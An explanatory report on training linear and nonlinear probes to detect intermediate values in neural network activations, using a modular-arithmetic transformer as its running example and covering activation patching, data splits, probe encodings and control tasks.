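# Linear and nonlinear probes for intermediate values in neural network activations

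## What is an intermediate value, and how does a probe look for one?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from the internal activations of a larger, already trained network. The quantity may be the part of speech of a word, the class of an object in a photograph, or a number that the network might compute on the way to its answer. If the probe predicts the quantity well on inputs outside its own training set, the activations carry that information in a form the probe can extract. Probe accuracy alone doesn't show whether the larger network uses the information.

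Researchers need such tools because nobody writes down the method a neural network uses. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are right, and the resulting weights determine the method. Researchers can inspect every operation, as the Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to causal methods for explaining networks, but tracing the operations one by one does not explain the network's behaviour in terms a person can use.

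### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the work described here uses transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors, one layer at a time. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the vector at one layer and one token position. A ten-token sentence therefore has ten activations at every layer.

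Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block moves information between positions, with each position drawing only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP block processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as taking its input from a running vector at a position, called the residual stream, and adding its output back into that vector. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding step turns the residual stream into a score for every possible output token.

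Older papers often use "embedding" or "hidden state" for what this report calls an "activation". The name of one technique covered later, counterfactual embeddings, uses the older term.

### Two routes to one answer

An intermediate value is a quantity that a hypothesised algorithm computes between input and output. For example, a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would probably think of Texas, the intermediate value, before Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for such steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. According to the summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model arrived at Texas internally before it predicted Austin, although the prompt didn't mention Texas.

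Arithmetic is easier to control as a test case than facts about cities, because nobody can list all the ways a large model might get from Dallas to Austin. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute (a² − b²) mod 113, the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. This network is the running example below. Its input is three tokens, a, b and P, where P is the same every time. The inputs a and b range from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible problems. The network produces its answer at the position of P. It receives the numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 is one more than 5, and it has to learn all the arithmetic from examples. After training on 60% of the problems, it answered all the others correctly.

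How it did so is less obvious, because a² − b² equals (a + b) × (a − b). A network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply their sum by their difference. For a = 5 and b = 3, squaring gives 25 − 9 = 16, and multiplying gives 8 × 2 = 16. The table shows both calculations for this input and two others, with every number reduced mod 113.

| a, b | a², b² | a² − b² | a + b, a − b | (a + b) × (a − b) |
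|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 25, 9 | 16 | 8, 2 | 16 |
| 108, 3 | 25, 9 | 16 | 111, 105 | 16 |
| 20, 7 | 61, 49 | 12 | 27, 13 | 12 |

The two answer columns agree in every row, and they would agree for all 12,769 problems because the identity is exact. If a network answers every problem correctly, its answers can't show which route it used, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. The two routes have different intermediate values. For example, replacing 5 with 108 leaves a² at 25, because 108 is −5 mod 113, but changes a + b from 8 to 111.

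Networks do diverge in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies a simpler task, modular addition, such as adding hours on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2 mod 12). Earlier research had found networks that solve it with an algorithm called the Clock. The paper found that networks of similar structure tend to learn a qualitatively different algorithm, the Pizza, and that some learn more complex solutions still. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other. However, what counts as a different algorithm depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both kinds of network as implementing a single abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and differing only in low-level detail. A claim that a network "computes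 a²" also depends on the chosen level of description, and it has to specify the quantity and its location in the network precisely enough for an experiment to prove it wrong.

### Reading a value out

In the running example, we look for intermediate values in the residual stream at P. This vector starts out the same for every problem because the token is the same, so any information it later contains about a or b must have come in through the attention block. We would expect to find a² and b² there if the network squares and subtracts, or a + b and a − b if it multiplies a sum by a difference.

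A probe tests that expectation. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on many problems, and records the activation at P for each one. The researcher then labels each recorded vector with a value calculated from the input, such as a² mod 113, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. The probe is scored on problems kept out of its training, because a probe that had only memorised its examples would fail on them. Repeating the procedure with a + b as the label gives a second score to compare with the first. Lepori and colleagues found that probes applied after the attention block could recover a² but not a + b, which suggests that the network squares and subtracts.

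Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They attached a simple linear classifier to each layer of image-classification networks and trained it to predict the image's class from that layer alone, without altering the network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error dropped from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they measured, decreasing at almost every step. Training directly required the classes to be easy to separate only at the final layer, so the steady improvement in the earlier layers was a by-product.

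No layer can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so Alain and Bengio explain this result by noting that a probe responds to the form of the information as well as its presence. A printout of an image file's raw bytes contains everything in a photograph of a lion, but a person would not readily recognise the lion from it. The same applies to arithmetic. Any activation that identifies a also determines a², so a probe with enough capacity could do the squaring itself. Alain and Bengio also found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random, so a good score does not show that the network has learned anything.

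Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the label the network was trained to predict, though they noted that any other label could be used. Language researchers had already begun to probe for other properties. Belinkov's critical survey, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the practice to two studies from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon probed the hidden states of translation systems and vectors for whole sentences. One motive was to find out how much grammar such systems had learned, since unlike their predecessors they had no explicit component for it.

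### Solving, decoding and using

Belinkov writes the original network as a function f from input x to output y, and the probe as a separate function g from the activations at some layer of f to a property z. Training g uses x, the activations and z, but not y, so the probe's score cannot show whether f relies on z to produce y. Belinkov remarks that early work largely took this reliance for granted.

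Three questions about a network are easy to confuse. The first is whether it solves the task, which the arithmetic network does, since it answers held-out problems correctly. The second is whether a given value is decodable, meaning that a given kind of probe can predict it from the activations on held-out inputs. The third is whether the value is causally used, meaning that changing it inside the network changes the output as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A network can solve the task without a² being decodable anywhere, if it works from sums and differences. It can also contain a decodable a² that no later layer uses. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) advise treating a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses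 about causal use, to be confirmed by other means.

### Changing a value

The usual method is an intervention. The researcher runs the network up to some layer, replaces or edits an activation there, lets the remaining layers compute from the altered vector, and compares the output with that of a normal run.

The crudest replacement for an activation is a vector of zeros. When a language model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the sentence is English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that it calls for a location. Zeroing an activation harms the output if any of these mattered, so the result doesn't show which one did. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) instead recommends patching, in which the replacement comes from a run of the same network on another input. The choice of input determines what changes. Of the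 three features above, the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language, and "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

Lincroft and colleagues describe the procedure as three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers and positions. The operation has several names, including activation patching and interchange intervention. From here on, this report uses "interchange intervention" for swaps of all or part of an activation.

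A swap can have no effect even when the network uses the activation being swapped. Heimersheim and Nanda describe networks with backup components, which take over part of a task when the usual component fails. The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. When the right answer depends on two components, damaging either one is enough to spoil it, but both must be restored to recover it.

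A hypothesis about how a network does arithmetic can predict exact numbers. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then adding the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the first sum would be 4 and the answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the first sum would be 9 and the answer is 15. If some part of the network holds the first sum, then copying that part's activations from the second run into the first should produce 9 + 5 = 14. Neither run gives 14 by itself, so if the network produces 14, and also produces the predicted number for other pairs of inputs, it very probably computes the first sum and uses it.

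The same reasoning can distinguish the two ways of computing a² − b². Suppose one run has a = 5 and b = 3, with the answer 16, and another has a = 7 and b = 4, with the answer 33. If the network squares and subtracts, copying only a² from the second run into the first should give 49 − 9 = 40. If it multiplies the sum by the difference, copying only a + b should give 11 × 2 = 22. An answer that stays at 16 would suggest that the edited part plays no role at that point. Any other number is hard to interpret, since the edit may have damaged the activation without cleanly changing the value.

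Changing only a² is difficult. In a one-layer network, everything that happens at P after the attention block depends on a single vector. Copying that whole vector from the second problem copies all the information it holds about that problem, so the result is 33 however the network computes its answer. A test of a² has to change the part of the activation that carries a² and leave b² alone, but the parts aren't labeled. A probe trained to output a² seems useful here, because it responds to some features of the activation and ignores others. One can adjust the activation until the probe outputs 49 instead of 25, then let the network finish its computation. This is the idea behind counterfactual embeddings.

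## How is a probe trained, and which choices change the result?

An edit made through a probe can only be as good as the probe, and probes trained for the same value on the same network can give different results. The result can depend on which layer and token position the researcher reads, how they encode the value as a label, how they divide the data, and how they fit and score the probe.

### Fitting a probe to the arithmetic network

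In the running example, the value is a² mod 113 and the place is the residual stream at P, just after the attention block. Activations in the network that Lepori and colleagues trained are vectors of 128 numbers, so each of the 12,769 problems supplies one such vector, h, and one label, z, between 0 and 112. For a = 5 and b = 3, the label is 25. Training on 60% of the problems uses about 7,660 examples and leaves about 5,100 for the test.

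A linear probe converts h into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Wh + c)

W is a grid of 113 × 128 weights, and c, the bias, is a list of 113 constants. Together they produce 113 scores, one per label. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. This probe has 113 × 128 + 113 = 14,577 parameters.

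Fitting the probe means finding the W and c that minimise the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ(zᵢ)

N is the number of training examples and pᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The loss is log 113, about 4.7, if the probe spreads its probability evenly over the 113 labels, and 0 if it always gives the correct label a probability of 1. The fitting program computes how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss. Lepori and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.1, which controls the size of these adjustments.

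A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer has two sets of weights:

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + c₁) + c₂)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, the two sets of weights would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear. The loss is the same as for a linear probe. Lepori and colleagues used a hidden layer of 256 numbers, for a total of 62,065 parameters.

When the target is a quantity and not a class, a regression probe can output it directly:

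ŷ = w · h + c, with the loss L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here w is a single list of 128 weights and yᵢ is the true value. This least-squares problem can be solved exactly, without iterative training. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularisation.

Lepori and colleagues trained softmax probes of both kinds for the two squares and for the sum and difference. (They used −b² in place of b², which only renames the labels.) After the attention block, the probes had these accuracies:

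| Probe | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

Guessing among 113 labels gives about 0.9% accuracy, so neither probe detected the sum or the difference. Both probes have more parameters than there are training problems, so only their accuracy on held-out problems counts.

The linear probe's 0% accuracy is slightly worse than guessing, which may be due to the split between training and held-out problems. For a fixed a, every b gives a different sum, so the sum in a held-out problem never occurs with that a in the training set. A probe that has learned which sums occur with each a in training will therefore give the correct sum a low score.

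### Which activation to read

A probe can find a value only at a position where the network has the information to compute it. Activations at the position of a can't depend on b, which comes later, but activations at P, which comes last, can depend on both.

The choice of layer also changes the result. Lepori and colleagues found that their probes did worse on both squares after the MLP block, and they conclude that the network computes the squares in the attention block. The MLP block only adds to the residual stream, so its output must have partly cancelled or obscured what was already there.

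One can also probe the vector that a block adds to the residual stream, instead of the stream itself. In this network the two choices gave nearly the same scores, but they could differ more in a deep network. A value that layer 2 wrote into the stream may still be there at layer 10, so a successful probe of the stream at layer 10 doesn't show that layer 10 computed it.

Errors in storing the activations are easy to miss, because a probe can be trained on faulty vectors as easily as on good ones. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested whether a probe could detect when a language model overrides a passage with its own memory. The probe was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one model, Mistral-7B, it scored 0.534. Yen then found that the software had inserted the start-of-text marker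 twice. Removing the duplicate changed the score and the layer that the procedure selected.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, found a worse case in Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures. The published weights lacked 128 parameters that the published code expected. The software would have filled the gaps with random numbers and run anyway, producing activations that were partly noise, so the team used an earlier version of the model. Numerical precision seems to matter less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes trained on activations stored at different precisions differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

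### Classes, numbers and circles

The probes for a² treat the 113 possible values as unrelated classes. A regression probe would treat them as points on a line, which fits remainders poorly because 112 and 0 are adjacent modulo 113 but at opposite ends of the line.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared several encodings on the same activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, 800 additions of three-digit numbers and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign. They then trained probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer. A regression probe, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number, had low accuracy at all 26 layers. A softmax probe with one weight vector per digit and an MLP probe with 512 hidden units both reached about 92% in the last few layers.

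A circular probe did equally well with only two weight vectors. It projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), ŷ = 10θ / 2π

The ten digits sit around the circle at intervals of 36 degrees, so 9 is next to 0. The regression probe and the softmax probe are both linear in the sense used here, so the large gap between them comes from how the target is encoded rather than from hidden layers.

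The way a probe's target encodes a number can greatly change the conclusion. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) fitted circular probes by least squares to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using numbers up to 2,000. For a digit t, the target was the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10). Probing one digit at a time recovered the entire number in 91% of held-out cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral, while probing with a single circle of 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva concluded that the models represent numbers digit by digit and not as overall values. However, the single circle is a very demanding test because its positions are 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to turn one number into another.

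Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered whole numbers by using many circles at once. They studied the vectors that the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models assign to the integers from 0 to 999 before the first layer. Each model has only one such vector per integer, so the test has to use integers that were absent from training. An ordinary softmax probe has no trained weights for those. Their sinusoidal probe gives integer n the score

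(W_out sₙ) · (W_in x)

where x is the vector to decode and sₙ is a fixed list of sine and cosine values for n at many frequencies. Slow waves distinguish small numbers from large ones, and fast waves distinguish neighbours, much as the hour hand and minute hand of a clock share the work. The list sₙ exists for every n, so the probe can score integers that it never met in training. The two weight matrices and the fixed lists multiply out to one matrix, which makes this a linear probe with a restriction on its weights.

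The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect on almost all the models, and it beat two regression probes and a similar probe based on binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when Kadlčík and colleagues gave it random vectors or shuffled the integers, so the wave pattern alone could not produce the result. The probe did poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, even though that model got just 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A low score can therefore mean that the probe has the wrong shape for a value the network represents well.

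A small experiment suggests that the models' arithmetic also depends on the wave pattern. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four integers. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for those four to fit the probe better, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

These results concern vectors that have not yet passed through any layer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes at every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as cooking and medicine. They also let the probe learn the frequency, height and starting point of each wave. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but probes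 trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on sentences.

Finding waves in the activations is still no substitute for training the probe. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text and then probed their number vectors for the remainder after division by 10. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

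This scale puts guessing at 0% and perfect accuracy at 100% for any number of classes. The transformer scored 85% (an accuracy of 86.5%), and the LSTM scored at chance, even though its vectors had the stronger wave with period 10. This wave shows that the ten classes have different average vectors. In the LSTM, the vectors within each class varied so much along the directions in which the averages differ that the classes overlapped, and no linear probe could separate them.

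### Splitting the data

A held-out problem tests a probe only if the probe cannot answer it from a memorized training problem. Lepori and colleagues split the arithmetic problems by combination, so no pair of a and b appears in both the training and held-out sets. Every value of a still appears in both, paired with different values of b. A probe could therefore score 100% on a² by identifying a and using a 113-entry table of squares learned in training.

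A stricter split would put problems with a = 5 in the training set and problems with a = 108, which has the same square, in the test set. If the activation holds a² itself, the probe should still output 25. If it holds only the identity of a, nothing in the training data would teach the probe to output 25 for a = 108.

Circuit probing, the main method in Lepori and colleagues' paper, includes a related check. It searches for a subset of the network's weights whose output groups the problems by the chosen value, then classifies new outputs by comparing them with one stored example per label. If the outputs identified only a, the classification would be correct about half the time, because the stored example for 25 would come from either 5 or 108. It was correct 99% of the time after the attention block. The check is weaker than a strict split because the search for the weights had already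 used both members of each pair.

For number probes, the equivalent precaution is to split the data by number, so that no number appears in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the probe could memorise the vector for 42 from a training sentence and recognise it in a test sentence. Levy and Geva, Kadlčík and colleagues, and Štefánik and colleagues all split their data this way.

Near-duplicates split between the training and test sets are a common cause of misleading accuracy. Yen's data came in pairs, two versions of one question with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in each set, and the probe then gave the test version the label of its near-duplicate, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping each pair in the same set raised it to 56%. If the paired questions had shared a label, the same mistake would have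 inflated accuracy and been much harder to notice.

### Chance and correlated labels

The arithmetic problems have nearly balanced labels. Always answering 25 for a² is right 1.8% of the time, because two values of a have that square, and no fixed answer for a + b is right more than 0.9% of the time. Because the data include the full set of problems, each possible sum occurs exactly once for any a, so knowing a² gives no information about a + b. If the data had included only problems with b = 3, each value would have determined the other up to a sign, and a probe could have scored well on one when the activations encoded only the other.

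Data from real language use may have unbalanced classes or prompt features that predict the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. One outcome was more common, so a probe could have had high accuracy by always choosing it. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, was 0.874, while always choosing the more common outcome would give 0.5. Another probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly. On one group of questions, it beat always guessing the more common outcome but did little better than a predictor that used only features of the prompt.

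Some contrasts are so easy to detect that almost any probe will succeed. In Yen's main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to break up biographies in which Yen had altered a year, and it sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the true one. A probe trained directly on these cases separated the two outcomes with an AUC of at least 0.98 at every layer. But a probe trained the same way also perfectly separated two versions of the source text, a distinction that has nothing to do with the model's memory overriding a passage. The first probe's high AUC is therefore weak evidence that it had found anything specific to the conflict between memory and passage.

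Small datasets have a similar problem. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), each activation had 8,192 numbers and there were only 100 examples, so a probe could fit the training labels perfectly even if they were unrelated to the activations. The study scored each probe only on examples outside its training set, and chose the strength of the penalty on large weights without using those examples. It then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, to measure the scores it produces when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

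### Probing across depth and training

Training a separate probe at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Sun and colleagues used such curves to test whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5 of Gemma, MLP probes could read the individual digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes could work out the sum from the inputs alone, they should have been able to predict it at that layer too. But they predicted the first digit of the correct sum with high accuracy only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues infer that the model had by then built up at least partial information about the result.

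Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, measured decodability across both depth and training time. The data came from an artificial grammar in which a starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and three rounds produce a sentence of up to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols. The transformer had to predict the last token from all the others. It never received the symbols from the intermediate rounds, but Parley knew them for every sentence and could use them as labels.

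The inside-outside algorithm, the best possible method for this task, works in two passes. The inside pass moves up from the tokens, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass moves back down, using the surrounding context to narrow the options for the missing token. If a transformer does something similar, the hidden symbols should become decodable before the prediction is complete.

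Parley trained a separate softmax probe for each layer k and training step t:

q = softmax(W⁽ᵏ'ᵗ⁾ h⁽ᵏ'ᵗ⁾ + c⁽ᵏ'ᵗ⁾)

Each probe used 32,768 activations, and Parley saved the network at four points between step 1,024 and step 2,097,152. The token position probed depended on the symbol. For example, Parley looked for a symbol covering the first nine tokens at position 9, the earliest position that can draw on all nine. Besides accuracy, Parley reported the cross-entropy loss divided by log 8, which is 1 when a probe gives all eight symbols equal probability. The loss is useful because even the best possible method often cannot be sure of the last token, and that method's loss can be calculated and compared with the probe's.

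The network's own loss fell in stages during training, and another hidden symbol became decodable at each stage. The first was a symbol covering three tokens near the end of the sentence, and the last covered the first nine tokens. In trained networks of 6 and 12 layers, probe accuracy on the hidden symbols levelled off at about the middle layer, while accuracy on the final token kept improving through the second half of the layers. This order fits an inside pass followed by an outside pass, though the probes alone can't show that the later layers use the hidden symbols.

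The result also depended on the training data. When every sentence had the same branching pattern, a three-layer network did not need this division into halves, and one more stage of the prediction became decodable at each layer.

Plots of probe accuracy over training can mislead when the label is easy to derive from the input. Lepori and colleagues trained another network on (a² + b) mod 113, using a third of the problems. It memorised these first and took until about epoch 17,500 to solve nearly all the others. Very early in training, long before the network generalised, both linear and nonlinear probes could decode a² almost perfectly. Because a alone determines a², this early success does not show when the network began to compute the square.

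### Choosing a layer and repeating the run

The highest score on a depth curve is likely to be too high, because it is the maximum of many noisy scores. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared this method with taking the peak of 12 layers, and the peak was higher by between 0.001 and 0.019 on average, depending on the task. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) did the same with random seeds, choosing settings on two seeds and scoring them on the third.

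The bias in that comparison was small, but the risk grows when there is little data and scores differ widely between layers. Yen also applied a probe trained only on question-answering data to the biographies, where its AUC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. At layer 28, 95% of randomly chosen directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so the 0.98 is weaker evidence than it would be if random directions all scored near 0.5. Yen tested 21 layers and corrected for the number of tests, since one layer in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance. Only layer 28 remained significant, and only under two of the three ways of drawing the random directions.

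Finding the layer where a value first becomes decodable is harder still. A common rule takes the first layer at which the score exceeds a threshold and stays above it for several layers. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested this rule on artificial data with 65 layers and a weak signal introduced at layer 20. When they required three layers in a row above the threshold, the rule placed the start of the signal at layer 1. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a score that is high by chance at one layer is likely to be high at the next, and three layers in a row provide much less evidence than three independent tests.

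On activations from the protein model with shuffled labels, the three-layer rule gave false alarms in 12% to 17% of cases. Requiring five layers lowered this to 4% to 7%, close to the 5% target. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used the same shuffle at every layer. Shuffling each layer separately would have removed the correlation between layers that causes the false alarms.

Repeating the whole run with different seeds shows how much a probe's score varies by chance. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy across three seeds ranged from 0 to 0.064, depending on the model. For one version of Gemma 4, the three accuracies were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625, so a single run could have suggested either a weak signal or none. A seed can control the probe's starting weights, how the data is split, or both. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) varied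 both, because a decision based on probe accuracy depends on the total variation.

The type of probe can matter far more than the random seed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that picking the best seed instead of the median improved the AUC by 0.011 on average. Replacing a linear probe with one that learns how much weight to give each token position raised the AUC from 0.824 to 0.933, a gain about ten times as large.

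## Should a probe be linear or nonlinear?

Linear and nonlinear probes led to the same conclusion about the network that computes a² − b². Lepori and colleagues also trained a network for which the two kinds of probe led to different conclusions. It solves two tasks, and its input has five tokens: a task marker, three numbers a, b and c, and a separator where the network outputs its answer. Both tasks use the intermediate value a mod 29. Task 1 combines it with b mod 31 and does not use c, while Task 2 combines it with c mod 23 and does not use b.

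Lepori and colleagues probed the residual stream at the separator after the attention block, one task at a time. Both linear and nonlinear probes decoded the two values needed for the current task with high accuracy. Only the nonlinear probes also reliably decoded a remainder of the number that the task does not use (c in Task 1 and b in Task 2).

The extra result probably comes from leakage. Attention gives every visible token at least a little weight, so a trace of c can reach the separator even in Task 1. A nonlinear probe could use that trace to identify c and then work out the remainder itself. The information is there, but Task 1 doesn't require the network to compute the remainder. Researchers disagree about whether a probe should detect such a value.

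### The argument for simple probes

The argument for linear probes is that probing is meant to teach us about the network, not the probe. A flexible probe that can identify the inputs from an activation can also learn to calculate values from them, so it would succeed whether or not the network had calculated them. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so according to this argument, if it succeeds, the network must have done any other computation needed to get the value.

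*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on models of atoms and molecules. It first subtracted from the activations everything that a linear function of chemical composition could predict, then probed what was left for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear probes had an R² of about 0, where R² is the share of the variation in a value that a probe predicts. Gradient boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. The paper calls the trees' higher scores inflation and recommends linear probes for such data. But the trees also detected real nonlinear traces of composition that the subtraction had left behind.

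The weakest step is the claim that a linear probe computes little itself. In a space of 128 dimensions, the 113 values of a can give 113 activations, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Some linear map then sends each activation to any chosen label, so a linear probe could learn squares or random numbers equally well. A case of this kind occurred in Lepori and colleagues' network for a² + b, where linear probes decoded b² perfectly although the task doesn't need it.

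### The argument for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a value z and an activation h:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the entropy of the value, the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone looks at the activation. For a² mod 113 this is 5.83 bits. H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate this second quantity directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, measured in bits, can never be lower. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

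I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − (the probe's loss)

If a linear probe for a² had a loss of 0.5 bits, the activation would hold at least 5.33 bits of information about a². If a nonlinear probe had a loss of 0.1 bits, the activation would hold at least 5.73 bits. Both bounds would be correct, but the second would be closer to the real amount. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe that performs best, however complex it is. On their view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activation encoding the value, because the probe could not succeed without the information.

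The same theory has an awkward consequence. No layer can add information that the network's input x lacked, a principle known as the data-processing inequality:

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)

Pimentel and colleagues go further by assuming that no two inputs produce exactly the same activation. One could then in principle recover the input from the activation, so no information has been lost either. They applied this argument to BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into one vector per word or word piece. Under their assumption, BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, so we learn nothing about BERT by measuring how much they hold.

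The two hypotheses about the arithmetic network's algorithm differ in which values the network makes easy to read, and mutual information doesn't measure that. If all 12,769 activations at P are distinct, they hold the full 5.83 bits about a² and the full 6.82 bits about a + b, yet neither kind of probe got above 1% on a + b.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They write that a perfect probe would provide insight into language and not into the activations, and they urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, which they don't attempt themselves. Their argument for strong probes holds when measuring how much information is present. Someone who wants to know which values a network has computed is asking about ease of extraction, and needs to limit or penalize the computation the probe does.

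### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn when its labels don't depend on the property it is meant to detect. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and one task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping the overall frequency of the tags about the same. They then relabelled the text with these tags, so if they gave "dog" a verb tag, it was labelled a verb in every sentence.

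Grammar is no help in predicting these labels. A probe can only identify each word and memorise its tag, and it can still score well on held-out sentences because most of the words also occur in training. The control-task gap is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. (Hewitt and Liang call this selectivity, a word that research on interventions uses for something else.)

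Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on. For example, a subject depends on its verb. For the control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two word vectors it compares. The nonlinear probes in the table have one hidden layer.

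| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency, nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so it mostly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Cutting the layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a common way of restraining a probe by zeroing random entries during training, did not reliably widen the gap between real-label and random-label accuracy. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, reaching 71.2% accuracy on the random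 labels. For dependencies, the nonlinear probe was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear one, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe may sometimes be the better choice.

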